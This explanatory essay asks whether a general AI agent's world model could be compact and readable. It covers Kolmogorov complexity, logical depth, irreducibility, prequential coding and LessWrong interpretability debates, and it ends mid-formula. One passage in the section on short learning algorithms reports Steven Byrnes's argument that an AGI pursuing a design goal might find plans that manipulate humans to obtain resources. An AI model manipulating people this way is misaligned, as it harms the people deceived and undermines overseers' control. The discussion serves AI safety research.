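# Whether a generally intelligent agent can have a compact world model, and what evidence would settle it

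## The question and where it comes from

A physics textbook and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both hold information about how the world works, and a person can use either to make predictions. The language model is much larger and much harder to read. The textbook's chapter on pendulums gives a short formula, defines every symbol in it and explains the reasoning that leads to it, and a student can check all of this. The language model stores what it has learned in up to trillions of numbers, and someone who opens the file finds only those numbers. But it covers far more than the textbook, including a good deal about the price of bread and how to calm an angry customer, which the textbook leaves out.

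An artificial agent that could take on almost any task would need to know about things as different as pendulums, bread and customers. Some researchers hold that such an agent's knowledge must be enormous, and that people will never read it as they read a textbook. Others hold that it could be short, or at least organized well enough for a reader to navigate. The answer affects whether people could check what a powerful system believes before they rely on it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes tools that would reveal what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) knows and nothing else about it. Even with only these tools, people could see the system's knowledge and add or remove concepts.

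### World models and the agents that use them

A world model is the stored information an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what its own actions would cause. The idea is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to 1943, when the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out several actions and pick the best. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-built model of toy blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Nobody managed to extend hand-built models to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, saying that the world is its own best model. Neural networks revived the idea because a network can learn its model from data.

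Researchers still disagree about how much the term "world model" should cover. Some reserve it for a coherent model, like a street map. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers at Harvard and MIT tested a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. It had learned no coherent map of the streets, and its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of them at random. In the strict sense it had no world model, but under the definition given above it had a poor one made up of local rules of thumb. The broader definition suits a question about size because a collection of such rules takes up room too, in this case probably more than a map would have.

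A general agent is a system that can pursue a wide range of goals in the real world about as well as a capable human, or better. Until recently, researchers disagreed about whether such an agent needs a world model at all. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues formally that any agent that can generalise to goal-directed tasks of several steps must have learned a predictive model, but it leaves the size of that model open. The definition does not require success at every goal because no single agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves this and gives a method for certifying the particular steps an agent does predict well. A general agent may therefore know some parts of the world in detail and others only roughly.

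An agent's world model is distinct from its learning algorithm, the procedure that builds and updates that model from data. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts repeatedly to improve its predictions. The learning algorithm behind GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is fairly simple, but the trained model has 175 billion parameters.

### Measuring size in bits

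Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language, so it can measure both a book and a network. A compact world model is one with a short description length. A textbook of a thousand pages, with 3,000 characters on each, takes three megabytes at one byte (eight bits) per character, leaving out the pictures. A network with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes, as much as about 670,000 textbooks.

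Those are the files' actual sizes, and a file can be much longer than it needs to be. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x) and named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, excludes this excess. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x.

Let x be a row of a million zeros. Written out digit by digit, it takes a million bits. The Python command `print("0"*1000000)` produces the same row and has 18 characters, or 144 bits, so in Python K(x) is at most 144. A row recording a million fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, also takes a million bits to write out, but almost certainly no program much shorter than that produces it. There are $2^{1000000}$ possible rows of that length and fewer than $2^{999980}$ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, each of which outputs at most one row. So fewer than one row in $2^{20}$, or about one in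 a million, has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

No general procedure can compute K. Finding a short program for x proves that K(x) is no larger than the length of that program, but searching and finding nothing proves very little, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of. Similarly, if engineers needed a trillion parameters to store some body of knowledge, that sets only an upper bound on its description length.

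The value of K also depends on the programming language, though less than one might fear. Suppose that x has a much shorter program in language B than in language A. A programmer who has to work in A can first write an interpreter for B, meaning a program that reads B code and carries it out, and then append the short B program. Hence

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

where c is roughly the length of the interpreter. The constant c depends on the two languages and stays the same whatever x is. If the interpreter takes up one megabyte, it dwarfs the program for the million zeros. Set against a two-terabyte network it is one part in two million.

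This also means that no one can make a world model compact by inventing a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole model. An interpreter for that language, written in Python, would have to contain the model, so c would be as large as the model itself. The constant is negligible only between languages that don't have the model built in. It also bounds only the length of the translated program, not how long the program takes to run or whether a person could follow it.

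### How the dispute arose

Most of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued against the common view that models built from logic, probability or cause and effect are readable and neural networks are not. His example was a small causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which wets the sidewalk and makes it slippery. Wentworth argued that the diagram looks easy to understand because of its labels. Replacing them with random strings would leave the mathematics unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what the diagram described. He added that one could even argue people are lucky deep learning is winning, since nobody looks at an unlabelled network and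 imagines that they understand it.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the point but thought Wentworth's title too strong. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to read than a deep learning model that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in any useful sense. The pseudonymous essayist gwern suggested the maxim that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes called this an exaggeration and would have said "too simple to be sufficient for AGI". Researchers who work on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, were more hopeful. One of them pointed to the Unity game engine as a large model of the physical world that is still far more readable than a learned network. But people wrote Unity by hand, and Byrnes was worried about models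 that a machine infers from data and that cover everything.

In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, tweeted that humans could not hope to align (give safe goals to) a system made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers in matrices. "Giant inscrutable matrices" became a stock phrase on the forum, and people were still arguing over the tweet three years later. The complaint seemed to imply that someone could have built AI out of something better, and Yudkowsky's readers could not agree on what that would have been.

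The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, replied that there was probably no better alternative. 1a3orn argued that any model that predicts the whole of human writing as well as GPT-4 does will be hard to understand at first, whatever its parts are, because it has to represent everything people write about. 1a3orn did not think this made networks permanently unreadable, and compared them to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, which looked hopeless until Kepler found his laws in them. 1a3orn also worried that talk of easier alternatives "distracts people with fake options".

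In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth drew on the theory of computation to respond to the tweet. He guessed that the alternative Yudkowsky had in mind was a clean, carefully commented program of the sort MIRI used to publish. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg that only a complex predictor can learn to predict complex sequences. If he is right, an elegant starting algorithm would do little for safety on its own.

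Under Wyeth's post, Byrnes wrote that he did not understand the tweet either, since the system has to store a great many facts like "tires are usually black" somewhere. In August 2025 he wrote his own post asking whether inscrutability had always been inevitable, and went through the tweet almost word by word. If the problem was the matrices, he argued, a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows would be no better, because learning that one numbered node connects to another with weight 0.034 tells a person nothing. If the problem was the word "billion", he doubted that 175 million numbers would be any easier to understand, and thought 175,000 far too few to hold what an adult knows. Yudkowsky might have meant that the inscrutable numbers were unavoidable and that people should therefore stop building AI, though Byrnes's impression was that Yudkowsky regarded them as a bad decision.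 Or he might have meant only that the science of interpreting networks was not yet good enough.

Commenters offered other readings. One argued from software security that engineers can often prove things about a program they wrote with proof in mind, but almost nothing about machine code from the internet, so the remedy is to restrict how people build AI in the first place. Another recalled MIRI's early plan to prove mathematically that a system would keep its original goals as it improved itself. Given such a proof, it would hardly matter if the finished system were unreadable. A third thought that one could once have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores each concept in a known format, even if there were a billion concepts. This last reading is the hardest to dismiss, because it is consistent with all of Byrnes's facts about tires and requires only that people know in advance what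 form the facts will take.

In his *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Thane Ruthenis proposed building something close to that, a powerful world model with no agent attached, written in a symbolic language. Reading it would be like getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard but which people know how to do. He believes this is possible because the world's own structure breaks down into simple steps, and he uses the language constant to argue that translation into a readable language would add only a fixed amount to the model's length. He wants the model to provide knowledge that could get humanity past the dangers of AGI, such as methods for enhancing adult intelligence, without anyone having to trust an agent. His optimistic estimate was three to five years.

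Ruthenis also offered between $5 and $100 to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind. Byrnes objected that an agent could keep learning about the world forever, down to the wrinkles in shirts, and that only an agent with goals has a reason to study some things and ignore others. Another commenter brought up Legg's theorem. Ruthenis answered that an object can have high Kolmogorov complexity and still be easy to navigate, as Wikipedia is.

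By 2026 the question had also reached academic papers. Quan Cheng's *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that if a set of human-readable rules could describe everything a language model can do, those rules would amount to an expert system, an older kind of AI that runs on hand-written rules. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists. The argument's weak point is that it generalizes from the rules people have managed to write to all the rules that could exist. Cheng's thesis is also limited to rules that a human can read, and a model that no human can understand might still have a short description.

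## Small, readable, well organised, quick to run: what "compact" can mean

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* lists "easily interpretable" and "well-structured" as separate requirements for a world model. Much of the dispute conflates these two properties with each other and with size and speed. A person who calls a world model compact may mean that it takes up few bits, that people can read it, that they can study its parts one at a time, or that it takes little computation to run. A model can have one of these properties and lack another, so evidence about one often proves nothing about the rest.

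### How to measure each property

Size in bits is the easiest to pin down, since it is the description length defined in the previous section.

Legibility depends on the reader as well as the model. Researchers could let people study the inside of a model for a week, then ask them what a given part stands for and what the model will do with inputs they have not seen. The difference between their score and that of people who saw only inputs and outputs would measure how legible the model is to readers with their training. A part named "tree" should not count toward legibility until someone has checked that it tracks trees, given Wentworth's point about labels in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

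Readers can also understand every part of a system and still fail to predict how the whole behaves. For example, one rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Even a child can follow it, but no one has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to get there.

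A model is well organised if a reader can understand one part of it without the rest. We could measure this by the share of the model someone has to read to answer a typical question, or by the number of places an editor has to change when a single fact changes.

A model is quick to run if it needs few computing steps to answer a question to a given accuracy. The number of steps varies with the question, so a figure for the whole model has to be an average or a worst case over a stated set of questions.

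### Cases that pull the properties apart

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence of bits that looks like coin tosses. If the program takes one kilobyte and the seed 128 bits, a million bits of output have a Kolmogorov complexity of less than 9,000 bits, whereas a million real coin tosses almost certainly have one close to a million. Someone who sees only the two sequences cannot tell which is which, because cryptographers design good generators to defeat every feasible test. The generator's code may still be readable, but obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before and nobody can follow it, for example by removing names and tangling the order of the steps. This usually makes the program longer, but a hundred-line program stays short by any standard that matters here.

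A telephone directory is the opposite case, large but readable. A million entries of 40 characters each take 40 megabytes. If the phone company assigns seven-digit numbers arbitrarily, each number carries about 23 bits that can't be compressed away, so the whole book can't shrink below nearly three megabytes. The directory is also quick to use because it is sorted. A reader can open it in the middle, discard the wrong half, and find any name by repeating this about twenty times. Shuffling the lines wouldn't make the file longer or any line harder to read, but finding a name would then mean reading half a million lines on average. Someone who has a number and wants the name has to read that many even in the sorted book.

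The Unity game engine is long but well organised. A programmer who wants to know why a ball bounces too high can read the physics code and ignore the sound code. The whole engine is too big for one person to understand, as are other large hand-written models, such as Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light behaves, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Good structure is less helpful to someone who wants to be sure that nothing harmful is hidden anywhere in Unity.

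The exact laws of physics fit on a few pages, but applying them to a real situation also requires a starting state. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Even in classical physics, recording each one's position and velocity as six four-byte numbers takes $6 \times 10^{23}$ bytes, as much as 300 billion of the two-terabyte networks from the previous section. Computing what they all do next would be hopelessly slow. Yet for most purposes the temperature, pressure and volume of the air are enough.

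*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers simulated worlds for testing AI agents. Simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet to test a simple robot would be infeasible and unnecessary, because the robot can't reach most of the planet or notice quantum effects. The paper therefore defines a world model by the agent's possible actions, the outcomes it can observe and the statistical relation between them. Many different models produce exactly the same relation. One of them stores every action and outcome so far, which always works but is far from compact.

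Choosing among these equivalent models involves a trade-off between memory and legibility. In an ordinary model of this kind, the memory holds a set of possible situations, each with a probability. Rosas and colleagues show that a model can need less memory if it uses quasi-probabilities, which follow most of the rules of probability but may be negative. Such a model is harder to read, because a weight of −0.2 on a situation has no meaning that a reader could picture. They conclude that no single world model is best on every count. Their result concerns the number of memory states a model needs while it runs, not the length of its description, but it shows that saving space can make a model less legible even when its predictions stay exactly the same.

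### Why a perfectly compressed file looks like noise

English text is full of patterns. The letter e appears far more often than z, and u nearly always follows q. A compression program saves space by exploiting such patterns, for example by giving common letters shorter codes. Each pattern it exploits disappears from the output, because the program could use any pattern that remained to shorten the file further.

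The argument can be made exact. Let p be the shortest program that outputs x, and write |p| for its length in bits. Suppose that some much shorter program q outputs p. Then "run q, and run whatever comes out" is also a program for x, and it is only a small constant c longer than q. That would make it shorter than p, which contradicts the assumption that p was the shortest. Hence

$$K(p) \ge |p| - c$$

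and p is itself almost incompressible, like the row of coin tosses.

Wyeth applies this to knowledge in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He writes that, insofar as understanding is compression, acquiring deep knowledge looks from the outside like packing a brain with white noise, although the right machine could execute that noise. If so, a system becomes harder for an observer to read as it understands the world better. Wyeth offers this as intuition rather than proof.

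The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to a model compressed as far as possible, and only to the form in which the model is stored. A zipped physics textbook also looks like noise, but unzipping it restores the text. An agent also need not compress its knowledge that far. Compressing the directory saves many megabytes, but finding one number may then require unpacking much of the book, so an agent with room to spare would do better to keep the plain version. Wyeth's argument is still a warning against trying to make a model readable by making it as short as possible, because the last stages of shortening remove the regularities that a reader would rely on.

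### Answers that arrive in time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. It treats a program that takes a billion years to output x the same as a program of the same length that takes a second. An agent that has to catch a ball or answer a customer can use only the faster program.

Time-bounded complexity repairs this by setting a deadline of t steps:

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

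When the time limit t is small, the shortest program that prints x in time may be one that contains x in full. As t grows, slower but shorter programs can finish in time, and $K^t(x)$ falls until it reaches K(x). *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) traces the idea to Kolmogorov's founding paper, which proposed studying how long a program must be when its difficulty is limited.

A string with a very short description can take extremely long to produce. For a list of a million programs, a row of a million bits can record which ones eventually stop, with a 1 for each that does and a 0 for each that runs forever. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses a row of this kind as an example of a string that should take very long to produce. Yet its description is tiny, because someone who knows only how many of the programs stop, a number that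 fits in 20 bits, can run them all side by side, wait until that many have stopped, and write 0 for the rest. As the list of programs gets longer, the waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

The physicist Charles Bennett gave a name to this kind of difficulty. The logical depth of x is, roughly, the time it takes to produce x from its shortest description. In Bennett's words, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes, it should reflect the work needed to expose a string's "buried redundancy". The rough definition has a flaw, because the very shortest program may be slow while another that is three bits longer is fast. Bennett therefore allowed some slack. As *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) sets out, depth at significance level b is the shortest running time among programs at most b bits longer than the minimum:

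$$\text{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : p \text{ outputs } x,\ |p| \le K(x) + b\,\}$$

A more complex object is not always deeper. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) gives three examples. A row of ones is shallow because a trivial program prints it quickly. A row of coin tosses has the highest possible complexity, but it is also shallow because its shortest description is roughly the row itself, which only needs to be copied. The digits of pi have a short description but take substantial computation to produce, so they are deeper than either.

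For a world model, the output to consider is the set of answers to many questions, each due within the deadline. Since $K^t$ is never smaller than K, a proof that an agent's knowledge has high Kolmogorov complexity would also show that every usable version of it is long. Proving that the complexity is low would not show that a usable version is short, because the short version might be far too slow to run. People who point to the brevity of physical law therefore also need to argue that a short model can answer the questions in time.

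### Computational irreducibility

An agent could escape this trade-off between length and time if it always had a shortcut. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through every day in between. A system is computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so the only way to know its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea, conjectured that most systems are irreducible.

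Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. One kind is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Under one such rule, Rule 30, finding the colour of a cell after a million steps takes about a trillion cell updates if you work forward from the start, and nobody knows a much faster way.

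Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the usual definition of irreducibility is too strict. A program might run through a slightly different series of states from the system's own and convert the last one into the right answer, which would hardly count as a shortcut. They therefore widen the definition to allow for such programs, and prove that no computation can reach the nth state of an irreducible system faster than simulation does.

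Byrnes brought up irreducibility in late 2024, in an argument with a researcher who hoped to automatically rewrite learned programs into a form people could understand. Byrnes replied that the rewritten programs would be less inscrutable, but still inscrutable. The visual world is complex, he wrote, and no algorithm can be arbitrarily simple and still capture it. He compared an image classifier with 100 million weights to one with five million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names, which would be only slightly easier to read.

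Byrnes may well be right about image classifiers, but the argument needs the claim that the facts about how things look can't be compressed into a short description, which is a claim about Kolmogorov complexity. Irreducibility doesn't establish this, because Rule 30 appears to be irreducible even though it is eight bits long and easy to read.

Irreducibility does help him indirectly, because the agent has a deadline. Suppose an agent often has to know the colour of the middle cell of Rule 30 at some step up to the millionth. It can store eight bits and do up to a trillion updates for each answer, or store a million bits and look the answer up. If there is no shortcut and too little time for the updates, it has to store more. A world full of irreducible processes would push agents toward larger models in the same way, but only where they need exact answers. An agent can decide whether to wear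 a coat without knowing the position of every air molecule.

Even an irreducible system has what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects that allow shortcuts. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he suggests that neural networks find these pockets in training, and that the pockets show up as clusters in the network's patterns of activity. He adds that human languages normally have no words for most of these clusters. If he is right, a network can be quick to run because it uses concepts that the people trying to read it don't have.

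### DragonGod's sense: not an ensemble

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, uses "compact" to mean "non-composite", and applies the word to the process that solves problems rather than to stored knowledge. General intelligence would be compact in this sense if one efficient method worked on all real-world problems, but not if every efficient general problem-solver turned out to be a collection of narrow ones, along with some machinery for choosing among them or making new ones.

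DragonGod leans toward the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart while they still recognize objects, and a very rare condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces. However, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn. A commenter objected that an agent able to build new specialists whenever it needs them is closer to a universal method than to a fixed set of specialists, since building them better would help in every field. DragonGod replied that the post had meant this kind of agent by an ensemble, but that getting better at learning new fields is not the same as getting better at all fields at once.

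Whether general intelligence comes from a single universal method affects how fast AI could improve, because progress on such a method would help in every field. This question has little to do with size. DragonGod's own example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. A short formula defines AIXI, although no program can carry it out exactly, and DragonGod counts it as composite despite its apparent simplicity. Conversely, a single universal method could still fill terabytes with what it learns.

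### What a person might be claiming

"Compact world models are possible" could therefore mean any of the claims below. "Possible" is also ambiguous, since a short model might exist without anyone being able to find it.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Some short program contains all the knowledge a general agent needs | A short program that produces the right answers, however slowly | Whether it runs in time, and whether people can read it |
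| A short program contains that knowledge and answers in time | A small model that passes broad tests at a useful speed | Whether people can read it |
| People can read a general agent's world model | Readers who correctly predict what the model will do in new cases | How large it is |
| The world model is well-structured | Readers who need to open only a small share of it for each question | Whether anyone can check the whole |
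| The laws of nature are short | A few pages of equations that fit the experiments | The size of the starting state and the time a simulation takes |
| A short learning algorithm can build the world model | Brief code that acquires broad knowledge from data | The size and legibility of what it learns |
| General intelligence is not an ensemble of narrow methods | Improvements in one field that carry over to unrelated ones | The size, legibility and speed of the world model |

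## Short learning algorithms and the large models they produce

In the late 2024 exchange where he brought up irreducibility, Steven Byrnes divided any learning system into three parts: a store of information about the world, a learning algorithm that updates the store, and an inference algorithm that queries it for answers. People write the code for both algorithms and for the form the store can take, such as a grid of numbers of a given size. They can read all of this code, but they can't read the contents of the store once the learning algorithm has been running for a while.

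A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters. The learning algorithm, backpropagation, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have improved the last prediction, and adjusts the parameter in that direction. The inference algorithm combines the parameters with the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes the algorithms that train and run transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as not very complicated, but not elegant either.

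A learned causal graph fits the scheme equally well. Suppose a machine builds a diagram like Wentworth's sprinkler example, but with a million nodes instead of five. Its learning algorithm adds, removes and reweights arrows until the diagram fits the data, and its inference algorithm calculates how likely a node's state is given the states of some others. A programmer could read both algorithms, but the graph would be unlabelled, like the one Byrnes imagined in his reply to Yudkowsky's tweet. Byrnes was very confident that AI systems would keep this three-part form at least until AI transforms the world.

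### Whether understanding the learner would help

The researcher arguing with Byrnes accepted that the store might be unreadable, but thought this might not matter. Someone who understood the learner well enough could change its code so that every model it builds has some desired property. For example, if people knew how the system stores concepts, they could write an algorithm that finds the fewest concepts a task requires and withholds the rest. The system would then be unable to think about manipulating people while working on most problems, even if that knowledge was in the store. The researcher also thought that the form in which knowledge is represented affects how readable it is more than Byrnes allowed. Neural networks can learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, by a roundabout method that uses waves, while the obvious Python program is easy to read.

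Byrnes replied that the Python program has no unlabelled parameters, and that an AGI could not do any real-world task that way. He also doubted that anyone could keep the system from learning about people. An algorithm that can discover cars by looking at a street will discover humans the same way, and the best plan for designing a better solar cell may involve manipulating humans, for instance to get money for more experiments. The researcher had suggested limiting how many moves ahead the system searches, but Byrnes pointed out that nobody knows how far ahead a system must search to find dangerous plans, which might be simpler than the safe ones. Anyone who thinks the format of the store matters for safety can assume a format, such as a causal graph, and try to work out what follows, though Byrnes guessed that very little would.

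Knowing the format of a model's weights does not give people control over what the weights store, but the code does fix whatever all possible sets of weights have in common. An engineer can prove from the code of a standard transformer how many calculations it will do on a text of a given length, whatever it has learned. The engineer can't determine from the code whether the model will learn that tires are black, because that depends on the training data. To control what the model knows, people have to choose the data or inspect the weights.

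### An upper bound on the trained model

Suppose that engineers keep the training code, the data and the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. If they run the code again, and the computer does its arithmetic in the same order, they get exactly the same model. A program for the model therefore needs only the shortest programs for these three things and a few lines that put them together. Hence

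$$K(\text{trained model}) \le K(\text{learning code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{random seed}) + c$$

where c is the length of those few lines. This is a case of a general rule, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give as $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$. The output of a computation can't be much more complex than the input and the program put together.

The trained model can be far simpler than its data. A network trained on a terabyte of coin tosses can learn nothing useful except that heads come up half the time. The bound also leaves out training time, as Kolmogorov complexity always does.

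#### AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human without seeing a human game. It played against itself and trained a neural network on the results. Finzi and colleagues put the network at tens of millions of parameters and the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes. Forty million parameters at four bytes each would take 160 megabytes. Suppose the training code takes 100 kilobytes and the random seed 16 bytes. The data add almost nothing, because the program generates every game from the rules. The trained network would then have a Kolmogorov complexity of little more than 100 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of its file size. If the code were ten times as long, the description would still be less than a hundredth of the file size.

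Recovering the network from this short description means repeating the training, which takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. A player with limited time per move needs the 160-megabyte network. Given unlimited time, an even simpler program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and picking the best move, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation produced the information in AlphaZero's network, at least for an observer who can't repeat that computation. In the terms of the previous section, K is small, but $K^t$ may be large when t is the time allowed for a move. Nobody has proved that it is large, and a small, fast program that plays equally well might exist.

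The example depends on an unusual feature of chess: its rules determine everything there is to know about the game. A general agent can't work out facts like the price of bread from a set of rules, so it has to get them from outside.

#### A language model

For a language model, the data are the largest term in the bound. A common recipe for using computing power efficiently is to train on about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so a trillion-parameter network needs 20 trillion tokens. Finzi and colleagues use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, to predict how well a model of a given size will do. According to this law, even an unlimited model would need about 2.44 bits per token to encode the text. The data then take about 49 trillion bits, or 6.1 terabytes, while the network takes two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The bound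 is useless here because it is about three times the size of the file that stores the network.

The same thing happens in experiments. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, and used each model to compress its own training data as it learned. The compressed data still took up more space than the model's parameters, which fill 400 megabytes at four bytes each.

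Neither calculation shows that a language model stores a lot of information. Most of those 6.1 terabytes record which words people happened to write, and the model doesn't have to store that. Finding out how much it stored requires a different measurement.

### Measuring what a model has absorbed

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels for a set of pictures they both have. They start with identical copies of an untrained network and the same training code. The network predicts the first label, and Alice sends Bob just enough bits to correct the prediction. If the network gave the right label probability p, this takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a label with probability 1/2 needs one bit and a label with probability 1/1024 needs ten. They both then train their copies on the label and go on to the next picture. As the network improves, the labels take fewer bits to send.

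This method, called prequential coding, goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to neural networks. One test used the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Listing their labels plainly takes about 199 kilobits. Prequential coding took 4.10 kilobits, and the trained network labeled 99.5% of new pictures correctly. Bob ends up with the trained network as well as the labels, so those 4.10 kilobits, together with the pictures and the training code, also describe the network, however many parameters it has.

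Digits are easy because a good network can predict the labels almost perfectly. Text stays partly unpredictable for even the best model, so most of Alice's bits would go on the words themselves. To estimate the size of the model alone, researchers subtract what the same data would cost if the finished model encoded them:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

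Here $Z_i$ is one training item, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that item, and $P_M$ is the finished model after M items. Each term is the item's surprise under $P_i$ minus its surprise under $P_M$. On a graph of the loss (the average surprise per token), the sum is the area between the curve and its final level.

Suppose a small network reads five million tokens of text, with these losses:

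| Tokens read | Average loss (bits per token) | Excess over the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Second million | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Third million | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Fourth million | 3.5 | 0 |
| Fifth million | 3.5 | 0 |

Sending the text takes 24 million bits, or three megabytes. The excess is 6.5 million bits, so the network learned about 0.8 megabytes of information. The measure gives a low estimate for both pure noise and trivially simple data. On coin tosses, the loss would stay at one bit per toss, so the estimate would be zero. On an endless row of the same digit, the loss would fall to zero almost at once, so the estimate would be tiny.

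The subtraction is only a rule of thumb, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Both quantities are upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexities, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't generally give a bound on the difference between the complexities themselves. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the result of the subtraction the regret. It argues that the regret should not be negative under any reasonable training procedure, because the finished model has trained on all the data and should fit them at least as well as its earlier versions did. The estimate measures how much a particular learning algorithm's predictions improved, but it doesn't show which facts the model holds or in what form. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the same caution about its own, related measure.

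### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues built this idea into a theory of how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within T steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|$$

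The length of the best program, $S_T(X)$, measures the structure in the data, and the second term measures what remains unpredictable. They call $S_T(X)$ the epiplexity of the data. In practice they estimate it from loss curves like the one above, or by a stricter method that Qiu and colleagues developed.

The time limit changes what counts as structure. The output of a pseudorandom generator is only noise to a learner that can't find the seed in time, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's epiplexity is then close to a small constant.

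They also trained networks on cellular automata. Each network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under Rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly and absorbed little information. Under Rule 30, they made no progress and absorbed almost none. Under Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high, because the rule produces moving patterns whose behaviour a network can partly learn. Each rule takes only eight bits to specify, so data from a very short program can lead a learner with limited computing power to build a large model. A short set of physical laws would therefore not by itself keep an agent's world model small.

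Requential coding, the stricter method, uses a teacher and a student network. The teacher trains on real data. The student generates candidate texts and trains on those selected to look as if they came from the teacher. The code records only these selections. When the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's, almost any candidate is suitable, so recording the choice takes very few bits. Anyone with the record of choices can rebuild the student by repeating its training, without the teacher or the real data.

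Qiu and colleagues used this method to describe models trained by the twenty-tokens recipe in roughly one bit per parameter, and the figure fell as the models grew. At the same level of performance, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones, even with about a hundred times as many parameters. A model's parameter count can therefore be a badly misleading measure of how much it has learned. The method is limited because it describes the student rather than the original teacher, and because it counts everything the student learned, including what it later forgot.

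For the trillion-parameter network, a rough estimate is possible from a formula that Finzi and colleagues derive by combining the area under the loss curve with the scaling law. For D training tokens it gives

$$|P| \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, D^{1-\beta}$$

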